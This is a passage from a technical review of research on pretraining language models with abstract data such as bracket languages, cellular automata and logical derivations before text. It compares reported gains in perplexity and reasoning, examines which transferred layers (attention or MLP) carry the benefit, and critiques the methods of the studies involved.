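depth(i) = opening brackets up to position i − closing brackets up to position i,

which must never fall below zero and must end at zero. For k-Shuffle Dyck, it can keep a separate count for each kind of bracket. Counting isn't enough for k-Dyck. In `([)]`, the counts for round and square brackets are both in order, but the string is badly nested. A program has to check that each closing bracket matches the most recent one still open, and C-RASP can't express this once there are two or more kinds.

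Under the expressivity hypothesis, a helpful source should be hierarchical and definable in C-RASP. 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck satisfy both conditions, k-Dyck is hierarchical but not definable in C-RASP, and copying satisfies neither.

Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models. After the first phase, they trained each model for 10,000 steps (about 665 million tokens) on C4, a large collection of web text. k-Shuffle Dyck led to the lowest loss on text, followed by k-Dyck, and both did better than a first phase on additional web text. 1-Dyck also helped, but copying did not help at any of the four durations they tried. Random strings led to a higher loss than having no first phase.

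The winner fits the hypothesis, but the rest of the ranking fits less well. k-Dyck, which is hierarchical but not definable in C-RASP, still beat 1-Dyck, which is both. This could be because 1-Dyck has only two symbols, in which case vocabulary size also matters. Copying failed, but this is hard to interpret because copying has neither property, and the experiment had no source that was definable in C-RASP but not hierarchical.

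Results from the other groups also suggest that pretraining data need not be hierarchical to help. Jiang and colleagues found that the set, sort and union tasks, which contain no nesting, all lowered perplexity on natural language. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, automata, which also have no brackets, did better than k-Dyck. Hierarchical sources therefore seem to be one good choice among several.

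Hu and colleagues also tested whether simple statistics of k-Shuffle Dyck were enough. They generated imitations of the bracket corpus by sampling each symbol based on overall frequencies alone, the previous symbol, or the previous two. All three imitations prepared models less well than the original, and the closest imitation was the best of the three. Short-range statistics may therefore help, but the rule that every bracket must eventually close provides a further benefit.

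A lower loss did not always go with better grammar. On BLiMP, a test in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair, all four formal sources improved accuracy, even copying, which did not improve the loss. A first phase on web text did not improve accuracy. After k-Shuffle Dyck, average accuracy rose, but some of BLiMP's subtasks got worse.

### How much text the abstract data replace

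Hu and colleagues express the benefit as a rate of exchange between abstract data and text, the marginal rate of substitution. In their illustration, one model reaches a certain loss after 10,000 steps on text, and another reaches the same loss after 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text. The 500 abstract steps have replaced 4,000 text steps, so

rate = (10,000 − 6,000) / 500 = 8.

The second run is also shorter overall, by 1 − (6,000 + 500)/10,000 = 35%.

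The largest experiment used a Pythia model with one billion parameters. Without a first phase, the model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When it trained on k-Shuffle Dyck first, it reached the same final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, including about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets. This saved 33% of the tokens, a rate of about 17.

Such rates tend to make small differences in loss look large, because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later. Late in a run, even a slight advantage corresponds to many text tokens. The rate is useful to someone who has to pay for training, but it does not mean that each bracket contains as much information as 17 text tokens.

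Jiang and colleagues measured the benefit in two ways. First, they kept the amount of ordinary data fixed and found that adding 0.1% to 0.3% abstract data clearly beat ordinary training. Second, they reduced the ordinary data until the model with the abstract phase only matched the baseline. That model needed only 55% of the original ordinary data for C4, 67% for CodeParrot (a collection of documented program code) and 86% for a set of mathematics exercises. Their models had up to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens.

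The best source depends on the target. On two smaller data sets, Jiang and colleagues found that set and union helped with both Wikipedia text and Java code, while sort helped only with the text. Their tests of single skills showed the same pattern, with brackets and Rule 110 each suiting a different task.

Lee and colleagues compared training first on automata with other first phases, in models of 1.6 billion parameters. Each first phase used 164 million tokens, and they tuned the learning rate for each method. The early work on frozen GPT-2 had produced misleading results by reusing one rate for everything. The table gives the final perplexity on held-out data, averaged over four runs.

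| Target data | No first phase | k-Dyck | Web text (C4) | Automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 14.66 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 13.82 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | 8.11 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 7.70 |
| CodeParrot (code) | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.84 |

Pretraining on automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. Pretraining on brackets lowered it almost as much on code, which also requires keeping track of what is open, but much less on both kinds of web page.

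In the most surprising comparison, models first trained on 164 million automaton tokens ended with a perplexity 5% lower than models first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The automaton-trained models also converged 1.4 times as fast, even though they had to learn their token embeddings afresh, while the text-trained models kept theirs from the first phase.

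The experiment shows that automata are a better warm-up than text, but Lee and colleagues treat whether they could replace text in the main phase as an open problem. Both sets of models went on to train on about nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, so a first phase on text gave a model more of what it was about to get anyway. That phase was also a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so adding it is not the same as making one continuous run longer.

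They suggest two reasons for the difference. Early in training on text, a model mostly learns shallow local patterns, whereas every automaton sequence requires the model to infer a hidden rule and keep applying it. Text is also repetitive, while each automaton sequence follows a new rule. Both reasons are plausible, and the trained models do have more induction heads than random ones, but no experiment tests them separately.

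A better weight scale explains very little of the gain. Lee and colleagues gave a model with 400 million parameters random weights that matched simple statistics of the automaton-trained ones. Its perplexity on OpenWebText was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for an ordinary random start and 16.32 for the real automaton-trained weights. The statistics account for about 4% of the improvement. Wu and colleagues found a much larger share for their toy task, but they measured it on different follow-up tasks.

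Lee and colleagues also found signs of overlap between the two kinds of data before any switch. While a model trained only on automata, its loss on text, with the text's tokens mapped onto the automaton vocabulary, fell at first. Loss on automata also fell while a model trained only on text. Both effects were mild, and they reversed or faded as the model specialised. They are weak evidence of any deeper similarity, because a model could make this kind of progress just by learning that recent tokens tend to recur.

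### Images

Shinnick and other colleagues applied the same idea to images in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2026). They used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the warm-up phase, they trained the network on symbol sequences from formal grammars and similar programs, bypassing the layer that normally turns patches into vectors. They then trained it on photographs as usual. Using 1% of the training budget for the warm-up raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by a little over 1.7%.

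Strings of brackets have no obvious statistics in common with photographs, so the gain on images can't depend on the abstract data's resemblance to language. Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign that abstract data may build mechanisms useful for any kind of input. But weights that are simply easier to train would also help with any kind of input, so the result on images fits both explanations.

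### Dose and complexity

Hu and colleagues trained on each abstract source for between 500 and 4,000 steps, or roughly 30 to 260 million tokens. With the sources that helped, the later loss on text followed a rough U shape, falling and then rising as this first phase grew longer. k-Dyck worked best at around 1,000 steps and k-Shuffle Dyck at 500. Because 500 steps was the shortest duration they tried, an even shorter phase might have worked better for k-Shuffle Dyck.

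Jiang and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of abstract tokens and the improvement, and a small number was often enough. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the relation depended on how many states a cell could have. The benefit was greatest at an intermediate number of tokens when cells had 10 or 15 states, but with only two states, and so a vocabulary of 16 patches, it was still growing at the largest number tested. Perhaps a model overspecialises more easily on a complicated source, but nobody has tested this directly.

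It is also unclear whether the best amount of this pretraining is a fixed number of tokens or a share of the whole run. The 30 million or so tokens that suited k-Shuffle Dyck were about 5% of the text that followed in the smaller experiment. In the run with a one-billion-parameter model, a similar number was under 2%. Lee and colleagues' largest run used 164 million automaton tokens before 98 billion tokens of text, or less than 0.2%.

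The complexity of the source matters too. Lee and colleagues sorted automaton sequences by how far gzip could compress them and trained models on each group. The least compressible group, with a compressed size over 50% of the original, worked best for OpenWebText, while a more regular group, at 30% to 40%, worked best for code. The target data differ in the same direction, with web text and mathematical pages compressing to between 60% and 70% of their size and the code to 32%.

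Lee and colleagues propose matching the complexity of the abstract data to that of the target. This would be useful because measuring compressibility takes seconds, while a full training run takes days. So far the evidence comes from very few corpora, and the two with similar compressibility are both web pages. Code also differs from web pages in many ways besides compressibility. A better test would use several corpora of the same kind that differ in compressibility.

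### Gains on reasoning tests

Because perplexity doesn't always reflect changes in particular skills, Lee and colleagues also tested their 1.6-billion-parameter models on four sets of problems, in some cases after further training on examples. They sampled several answers per question and reported pass@k, the proportion of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a first phase on automata raised pass@32 from 36.6% to 37.9% and accuracy with one attempt from 3.8% to 4.4%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, there was no significant gain over a model without a first phase. The best pass@32 there was 14.3%, after a first phase on brackets. On another set of simple Python problems, automata raised pass@32 from 17.0% to 21.5%.

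The largest difference was on BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of reasoning questions. With four attempts, the automaton-trained models scored 36.5% and those without a first phase scored 25.9%. With one attempt, the scores were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 15.4%. The automaton-trained models' answers were therefore more varied and their successes were spread over more questions, which may be useful but isn't the same as reasoning better.

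Several of these differences are statistically significant by the usual threshold, but the tests were one-sided, each condition had four training runs, and there were dozens of comparisons. Lee and colleagues call the gains modest, which seems right.

### Whether the benefit lasts

Pre-pretraining would matter less if a model could make up the difference by training on text for longer. Cheng and colleagues ran the longest test relative to the size of the model. They trained a small transformer with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. One version had no first phase, while the others began with around 2.6 billion tokens of either logical derivations, brackets, or the set, sort and union tasks.

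All three first phases lowered perplexity early, and a small advantage remained until the end. The baseline finished at 11.183. The model that started with derivations and the one that started with brackets both finished at 11.074, 1% lower, and the one that started with set, sort and union finished at 11.088.

Lee and colleagues report a much larger effect after a run of almost the same length. Training first on automata lowered perplexity by about 6% in a three-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens from the same text collection. (Cheng and colleagues describe earlier studies, including this one, as generally limited to fewer than 10 billion tokens, but the three-billion-parameter run used far more.) The two experiments obviously differ in the number of text tokens per parameter.

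| Run | First phase | Parameters | Text tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, OpenWebText | k-Dyck | 1.6 billion | 9 billion | 6 | 2% |
| Lee and colleagues, OpenWebText | Automata | 1.6 billion | 9 billion | 6 | 6% |
| Lee and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu | Automata | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 20 | 4% |
| Lee and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu | Automata | 3 billion | 98 billion | 33 | 6% |
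| Cheng and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu | Brackets | 254 million | 100 billion | 390 | 1% |
| Cheng and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu | Derivations | 254 million | 100 billion | 390 | 1% |

A model trained on 390 text tokens per parameter has far more opportunity to learn from text whatever the abstract data might have taught it. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, though developers often train small models for much longer. If abstract data helps less as this ratio grows, it will be least useful for small models with long training runs.

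The other rows of the table do not show such a decline. On FineWeb-Edu, the gain from automata was larger at 33 tokens per parameter than at 20, although the model was larger too. Within the 98-billion-token run, the reduction in perplexity held steady and the saving in training tokens kept growing. The source of the data could explain part of the contrast with Cheng and colleagues, who did not test automata. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, brackets lowered perplexity by only 2% on OpenWebText. Training the same small model for 100 billion tokens, with automata first, would show how much of the difference comes from the length of training.

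The evidence for catching up is clearer for grammar, where a head start seems to disappear once there is enough text. In Hu and colleagues' short runs, every formal source improved accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, all four models reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens of text and stayed close together afterwards.

The models still differed widely in other skills. Cheng and colleagues tested them on elementary tasks such as copying a string, forming plurals and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Final average accuracy was 87.4% after derivations, 80.3% after brackets, 77.3% without a first phase and 76.8% after set, sort and union. A ten-point difference is striking when perplexity changed by 1%. Shinnick and colleagues' warm-up task similarly improved answers to multi-step questions without improving perplexity.

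The choice of tasks makes the ten points hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues plot results for all 130 tasks, but the headline average covers only 17. According to the main text, these are the tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%. That rule favours the pre-pretrained models, because it would exclude any task on which only the baseline reached 80%. An appendix describes the same 17 differently, as the tasks on which the skill had no clear point of emergence.

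The average may also be noisy. Each condition had a single full-length run, and some tasks have only 20 questions. With 17 tasks, a rise of about 86 points on two of them would account for the whole difference between derivations and the baseline. Cheng and colleagues also report that the model with derivations reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer text tokens than the baseline. But the baseline finished at 77.3%, so it must have passed 80% at an earlier checkpoint and fallen back, which means the token saving depends on when a fluctuating average first reached 80%.

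Cheng and colleagues also did not match the total amount of training. The baseline skipped the first phase's 2.6 billion tokens and got no others in their place, so it trained on about 2.5% fewer tokens than the other models. This can hardly explain the ten-point difference on the skill tasks, but it might account for some of the 1% difference in perplexity. In Lee and colleagues' three-billion-parameter run, the extra tokens were less than 0.2% of the total, too few to matter much.

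The comparison between derivations and brackets has a different weakness. The numbers of tokens were similar, but derivation sequences could be up to 2,048 tokens long and bracket sequences only 128. The learning rates also differed, and training on derivations counted only errors in the next line of the proof. Derivations may have done better because of their logical content, or because the model practised using information from much further back. The model may also have been trained on too many brackets, since Hu and colleagues found U-shaped curves and 2.6 billion tokens is more than eighty times the amount at which k-Shuffle Dyck worked best for them.

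Cheng and colleagues also found that the model with derivations lost less accuracy than the baseline when compressed. When they set the 40% of weights that contributed least to zero, the model with derivations fell from about 87% to 74.5% accuracy on the 17 tasks. The baseline lost about a quarter of its accuracy, which would leave it near 58%, so the gap grew from ten points to about sixteen. These measurements come from the same tasks and the same single runs, but a gap that widens when weights are removed is harder to explain by a few lucky answers at the final checkpoint.

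## What the transferred weights carry

Abstract training changes nearly every weight in a network, and the later gain on text could come from any of those changes. To narrow down the source, researchers have erased something from the trained weights and checked whether the gain remained, or transferred only some of the layers. A few have also looked for a particular mechanism and disabled it.

### Scale, sharpness and hand-built weights

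The simplest control replaces the trained weights with random ones that have the same mean and standard deviation in each layer. Random weights with GPT-2's statistics recovered most of the benefit on several of Lu and colleagues' tasks, but did worse than default random weights on CIFAR-10. So GPT-2's weight scale is not better in general. It may suit only GPT-2's own arrangement of weights, or it may need a different learning rate from the single one Lu and colleagues used.

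Estimates of how much scale explains differ widely. By Wu and colleagues' figures, it accounts for three fifths of the benefit of their toy task, while Lee and colleagues found only 4% for automata. Differences in the later training may explain some of this gap. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each starting point and then trained on billions of tokens, so the optimiser had plenty of opportunity to correct a poor scale. Wu and colleagues trained their models on specific tasks such as summarisation, where a slow start probably hurts performance more.

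Lee and colleagues also tried mimetic initialisation, a recipe from Trockman and Kolter (2023) for building weights that imitate trained ones without any training. An attention head compares tokens through two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and moves information through two others, W_V and W_proj. The recipe chooses them so that

W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ α₁Z₁ + β₁I and W_V W_projᵀ ≈ α₂Z₂ − β₂I,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are random matrices, I is the identity matrix, and the α and β values are settings. The β₁ term makes a token attend more to tokens whose vectors resemble its own. In a model with 400 million parameters, the best settings that Lee and colleagues tried gave a perplexity of 17.81 on OpenWebText, only 0.02 below an ordinary random start. A general tendency to attend to similar tokens is therefore not enough to reproduce the benefit of automata.

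Shuffling the weights within each layer is a stricter control for scale. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the best starting weights they had for each of four small tasks. In a separate test, they added random noise to the same weights. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on the task, averaged over ten runs.

| Starting weights | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
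| Abstract training, intact | 98.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| Shuffled | 17.2 | 61.0 | 82.9 | 94.2 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 98.6 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 96.0 |
| Noise of 0.05 | 50.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 71.9 |
| Noise of 0.10 | 32.9 | 56.4 | 83.6 | 37.9 |
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |

Shuffling removed more than 90% of the gain on retrieval and ordinary addition. Sorting kept about 70% of its gain, so most of the benefit there seems to come from scale, or from something else that survives shuffling. Jiang and colleagues describe sorting as the only exception, but reversed addition also kept nearly half of its gain. However, accuracy on reversed addition varies so much from run to run that the original gain is less than two standard errors.

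The results with noise are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues conclude that precise weight values matter, but adding noise also makes the weights larger. At the highest noise level, sorting accuracy fell to 37.9%, below the 82.7% reached from a random start, so the noise did more than erase what the network had learned. On reversed addition, a noise level of 0.05 did no harm.

Abstract training might also help simply by making attention sharper. A head can spread its attention over many tokens or concentrate it on one or two, and its entropy measures the difference:

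H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. Jiang and colleagues looked at a model that had trained on the stack task and then on retrieval. Five of its eight heads had an entropy near 0.8, equivalent to dividing attention evenly between about two tokens. The other three were near 3.0, or about twenty tokens. When Jiang and colleagues transferred only the three sharpest heads, the new network did as well as with all the attention weights, and sometimes better. With the three most diffuse heads, it did about as well as with random ones.

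To test whether sharpness alone was responsible, they took a network with no abstract training and added a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8 while it learned the retrieval task. This network did much worse than the one with the transferred heads, which makes sense, since a head can concentrate on the wrong token as easily as on the right one. They tried the penalty only on retrieval, so sharpness might still explain more of the gain on other tasks.

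### Transferring some layers and resetting the rest

Transferring only some of the weights helps to locate the useful structure. Jiang and colleagues first trained a tiny transformer on the set task, in which the model repeats a list without its duplicates. The transformer had two layers, with four heads in each, and used vectors of 16 numbers. They then copied its attention weights into a new network, gave the MLP layers fresh random weights, and trained the whole network on the retrieval task, often called "needle in a haystack". This let the new MLP layers adapt to the old attention layers.

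Without abstract training, the network retrieved the right value 11.3% of the time. Transferring all the set-trained weights raised this to 18.9%, while transferring only the attention weights raised it to 88.9%, so the set-trained MLP layers must have been interfering. Several other abstract tasks produced the same pattern, but not all of them did.

| Abstract task | All weights | Attention only | MLP only |
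|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Copying | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Reversing a list | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Nested brackets (4-Dyck) | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Union | 9.8 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

These averages can mislead because individual runs seem to have gone either very well or very badly. With set-trained attention, the standard deviation over ten runs was 27.1 points, which is what we would see if nine runs reached about 97% and the tenth stayed near 11%. With all the set-trained weights, it was 26.6 points, as if one run succeeded and nine failed. Networks seem either to learn how to retrieve within the 10,000 training steps or not to learn it at all. If so, the 88.9% average for set-trained attention measures how reliably training succeeds from this starting point, not how much of the solution the transferred weights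 already contain.

Brackets are the most important exception because pretraining on them also helps with text. Transferring the full set of bracket-trained weights gave 98.3%, but neither the attention layers nor the MLP layers helped without the other, so whatever the network learns from brackets must be spread over both.

On the other three tasks, ordinary addition, reversed addition and sorting, bracket-trained weights were again the best or nearly the best, and again only when Jiang and colleagues transferred all of them. MLP weights transferred alone, whatever their source, did not clearly beat a random start on any of the four tasks. On reversed addition, MLP-only transfer mostly just avoided the harm that full transfer did, although Jiang and colleagues name this task as a case where the MLP layers carry the benefit. With set-trained weights, for example, full transfer gave 44.6% and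 MLP-only transfer 71.2%, compared with 76.4% from random weights.

### A model assembled from two others

If attention and MLP layers hold separate skills, it should be possible to combine layers from different models. Jiang and colleagues combined the attention layers of the set-trained model with the MLP layers of a model trained on Rule 110, then trained the resulting network on each of the four tasks.

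| Starting weights | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| Set, all weights | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 | 52.6 |
| Set, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Rule 110, all weights | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Rule 110, MLP only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 54.9 |
| Set attention with Rule 110 MLP | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

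The assembled network averaged 89.3% accuracy, the best in the table and 8.7 points above the network with set-trained attention and random MLP layers. Over four fifths of that improvement came from reversed addition, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 82.9%.

The reversed-addition results don't seem to fit Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the effects of different abstract tasks add up. The set-trained attention layers and the Rule 110 MLP layers each did worse than random weights when transferred alone, but slightly better when transferred together. The Rule 110 layers may supply a skill that set-trained attention can use, or almost any trained MLP layers might have suited those attention layers better than random ones do. Testing this would require pairing the same attention layers with MLP layers from other tasks, and with shuffled ones. Jiang and colleagues report only this pairing,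 which they chose because the two sources had complementary strengths.

### The disagreement over MLP layers

In the tiny models, then, attention weights seem more useful than MLP weights. With text as the target, two groups reached opposite conclusions.

Jiang and colleagues repeated selective transfer with a 12-layer model. On Java code without documentation, transferring only the attention layers gave the largest gain, but on Wikipedia text and C4, transferring only the MLP layers worked best. With MLP-only transfer, the model needed 42% of the original C4 text to match the baseline, compared with 55% when all the weights were transferred. On documented code and mathematics exercises, full transfer was best overall.

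Lee and colleagues started with all the weights of an automaton-trained model, reset some parts to random values, and then trained on text (OpenWebText) or code (CodeParrot). Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most on both. Resetting the MLP layers and layer norms improved performance on OpenWebText and made almost no difference on CodeParrot. They conclude that attention layers learn general ways of tracking dependencies, while MLP layers store patterns specific to the data.

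Both groups therefore find that attention weights help with code, but their results conflict on ordinary text. Their experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract data | Set, sort and union | Automata with a new rule for each sequence |
| Abstract tokens | Mostly 2 to 4 million | 164 million |
| Abstract vocabulary | About 100 symbols | 10,000 patches |
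| Parameters | 124 million | 1.6 billion in the main experiments |
| Web text | 655 million tokens of C4 | 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText |
| Web text per parameter | About 5 tokens | About 6 tokens |

The amount of abstract data is a more likely cause than the amount of text, which is nearly the same in both studies relative to model size. Lee and colleagues used about 80 times as much abstract data as the smallest amount that worked for Jiang and colleagues, or six times as much per parameter. A short phase of training on such data might leave the MLP layers in a state that suits many kinds of data, while a long one might fill them with details of automata that are useless for English. The larger vocabulary would make this worse, because 10,000 patches have more details to memorise than 100 symbols.

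Lee and colleagues also report the harm from MLP layers and layer norms together, so the layer norms may cause part of it. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, seems less important. Lee and colleagues used none in the abstract phase. Jiang and colleagues normally used 0.1 for text, but MLP-only transfer was still best on C4 when they lowered it to 0.01.

Jiang and colleagues find their own result puzzling, because many researchers think MLP layers store facts, and lists of symbols contain no facts about the world. The scale of the weights may explain the benefit, but they ran the shuffling test only on the algorithmic tasks, not on the MLP layers that helped with C4. If shuffled MLP weights helped just as much, there would be no need to explain how sorting numbers teaches a model anything about English. Training one model on each group's abstract data for the same number of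 tokens, and then transferring the same layers, would do much to settle the remaining questions.

Lee and colleagues measured how far back each attention layer attended on average. In a model trained only on text, early layers attended to distant tokens and late layers to nearby ones. A model trained first on automata showed the reverse pattern, even after long training on text. The first phase evidently had a lasting effect on how the model uses its context, although the measurement doesn't show that the reversed pattern is what lowers perplexity.

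### Induction heads

If attention layers carry something useful, the induction head is the obvious candidate. Suppose a model has read the sequence 7 2 9 4 7 and must predict the next symbol. In the usual account, a head in an early layer first adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for 2 records that a 7 came before it. At the final 7, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies its token, 2, into the prediction. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

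Induction heads work for any symbols, including ones that have never appeared together. That is why Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads are important for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

The retrieval task tests almost nothing but this mechanism, because the input ends by repeating one of the labels and the answer is whatever followed that label the first time. The abstract tasks whose attention weights worked well on retrieval also mostly require a model to find or compare earlier symbols. Pretraining on them may well have produced the matching part of an induction head, but Jiang and colleagues did not look for one and leave the mechanism to future work.

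Lee and colleagues looked for induction heads in models that had trained only on automata. They built test inputs by writing a random sequence of L tokens twice, for several values of L from 16 to 96. At position q in the second copy, an induction head should attend to position q − L + 1, the token that followed the same symbol in the first copy. For each head, they measured the average attention to that position and subtracted the average for control inputs, in which the second half was a different random sequence. A head that always attends a fixed distance back scores zero on this measure, because it does so whether or not the sequence repeats.

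They counted a head as positive if it scored higher than 99% of the heads in untrained random models, so about 1% of random heads are positive by construction. The automaton-trained models had 22 times as many positive heads, which is about 22% of each model's heads, or roughly 170 out of 768.

This is good evidence that automata teach a model to match repeated symbols, but weaker evidence about transfer. Nothing in a random model makes its heads favor the right position, so the threshold may be very low, and some of the 170 heads may attend to that position only slightly more than chance. The measurement also covers only where a head attends, not whether it copies what is there. Most importantly, a model trained on brackets or ordinary text would contain such heads too, and Lee and colleagues compared the automaton-trained models only with untrained ones. If induction heads explain why automata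 are a better first phase than text, automata should produce more of them than text does, or produce them sooner.

A test by Hu and colleagues suggests that better recall of repeated material does not by itself lower the loss on text. They gave models short passages in which a person writes down a list of words and later rereads it. They then measured the loss on the second copy of the list and on ordinary web text.

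| First phase | Loss on the repeated list | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.393 | 3.780 |
| Copying | 3.341 | 3.792 |
| k-Dyck | 3.338 | 3.743 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.297 | 3.741 |
| Web text | 3.354 | 3.754 |

Pretraining on copying improved list recall as much as pretraining on nested brackets did, but only the brackets lowered the loss on web text. Either brackets teach the model something else that matters for language, or copying also does damage that cancels the benefit. The second explanation is plausible because Hu and colleagues transferred all the weights. In Jiang and colleagues' tiny models, copying looked almost useless for retrieval until they left the MLP layers out of the transfer. Nobody seems to have tried training on text starting from only the copy-trained attention layers.

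### Switching off the heads that brackets did not need

Hu and colleagues tested more directly whether the 160-million-parameter Pythia model uses these heads later, which counting them does not show.

Hu and colleagues first trained the model on k-Shuffle Dyck and searched for the attention heads that mattered for it. The search gradually removed heads while keeping the loss on brackets as low as possible, until half of them were left. They recorded which heads remained, restored the complete model, and trained it on web text. They then switched off the half that the search had removed, replacing each head's output with its average value.

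After training on text, the model kept more of its performance with only the half of its heads that mattered for brackets than with a random half, both on web text and on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement. Hu and colleagues give p ≪ 0.001 for the difference. With only the opposite half, the model did poorly. If training on text had started afresh, the bracket heads would have been no more important than any others. The model also did worse with the bracket heads alone than with all its heads, so text training used the others too.

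This is the best evidence so far that the model reuses something from abstract training, because it comes from an intervention on the text-trained model. But it doesn't show what the heads do, or that they perform the same operation on brackets and on English. Some heads may be important for almost any data, for example because of the layer they are in. Repeating the test with copying as the first phase, which did not lower the loss on text, would help to rule this out. If the heads that matter for copying are just as important for text afterwards, their reuse can't explain why brackets are a better first phase.

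About 27% of the BLiMP grammar questions concern morphology, the forms of words, and the rest concern syntax and meaning. Removing the heads that weren't needed for brackets hurt morphology far more than syntax and meaning, which fits the idea that bracket training builds heads for sentence structure. But models trained on brackets first were also better at morphology than models that weren't, and the heads responsible for morphology seem to lie mostly outside the half needed for brackets, so some of the benefit must be indirect. Perhaps other heads can learn word forms because some already handle structure, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

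### Data that encourage learning from context

Training on different kinds of data might produce the same mechanism because the same strategy works on all of them. Chan, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tested this without language in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters paired with labels, and varied how the characters were distributed. The models learned to read a new character's label from the current sequence when the data had certain features of text. Characters came in bursts, so one that had appeared was likely to appear again soon, and there were many rare kinds of character. It also helped if the same character could have different labels in different sequences.

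In each case, remembering a fixed label for every character works less well and looking back at the current sequence works better. Reddy (2023) reproduced the main effects in a simplified version of the task and traced in-context learning to the sudden formation of an induction head. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that the ability can fade if training continues, as the model comes to rely on labels stored in its weights.

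Automata fit this account well. Lee and colleagues found that a few patches are very common and most are rare, much like words in a text. Because each sequence follows its own rule, the same patch can lead to different results in different sequences.

Brackets show that transfer to text does not require word-like frequencies. Hu and colleagues' program for k-Shuffle Dyck chooses among the kinds of bracket with equal probability, so all kinds are about equally common. But each opening bracket must eventually be followed by a matching closing bracket, and a model has to look back to know which ones are still due. This dependence on the current sequence may be what brackets, automata and text have in common. The description is broad, however, and would also apply to copying, which didn't lower the loss on text.

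### Lower-rank representations after logic

Cheng and colleagues looked for a change in the whole model rather than in a particular head. At many points during training, they passed 15,000 pieces of text through each of their four models and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. From these vectors they calculated the effective rank, which is lower when the vectors vary along fewer directions. In all four models, the effective rank rose early in training on text and fell later. The model that had started with logical derivations ended with the lowest values.

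They found a related change in the weights. The stable rank of a weight matrix is

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. It is 1 if a single direction dominates completely, and it grows as more directions matter. During the first phase, the stable rank fell only briefly in the models that trained on brackets or on the set, sort and union tasks. With derivations it kept falling until the end of the phase, in both attention and MLP layers.

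Cheng and colleagues suggest that this compact organisation explains why the derivation model loses so little accuracy when they remove some of its weights. This is reasonable, since a model that depends on fewer directions may have more weights to spare. But they never changed the rank itself, so their results don't show whether low rank makes the model robust.

The comparison includes only four models, with one full-length run each. Three shorter runs of each transferred model, to 10 billion tokens, gave similar patterns of similarity between layers, but this doesn't show that rank affects accuracy. The longer sequences and different learning rate of the derivation phase could also have both lowered the rank and raised the accuracy, without the lower rank causing the higher accuracy.

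The other models give further reason for caution. All three models with an abstract first phase generally began training on text with attention weights of lower stable rank than the baseline's. Yet the model trained on set, sort and union finished slightly below the baseline on the elementary tasks, and it lost 31.6% of its accuracy when Cheng and colleagues removed weights, more than any other model. The bracket model reached the same final perplexity as the derivation model but did not become as compact. Two networks in Roger and colleagues' forecasting experiments also reached similar errors, although one used far fewer directions than the other.

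A causal test would have to change the rank without changing the data. One could add a penalty that lowers an ordinary model's effective rank while it trains on text, and see whether the model becomes better at the elementary tasks or easier to compress. One could also use a penalty to keep the rank high in a model trained on derivations. If the model kept its advantage, the low rank would be a side effect of whatever it had learned from the derivations, much as sharp attention was a side effect in Jiang and colleagues' retrieval experiments.

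## How far the arithmetic was untaught

Ordinary training text, unlike brackets or automata, may already contain the task a model is later tested on. "Untaught arithmetic" can mean that a model had no separate arithmetic objective, that its training text contained no arithmetic, or that it never saw the particular sum it solved.

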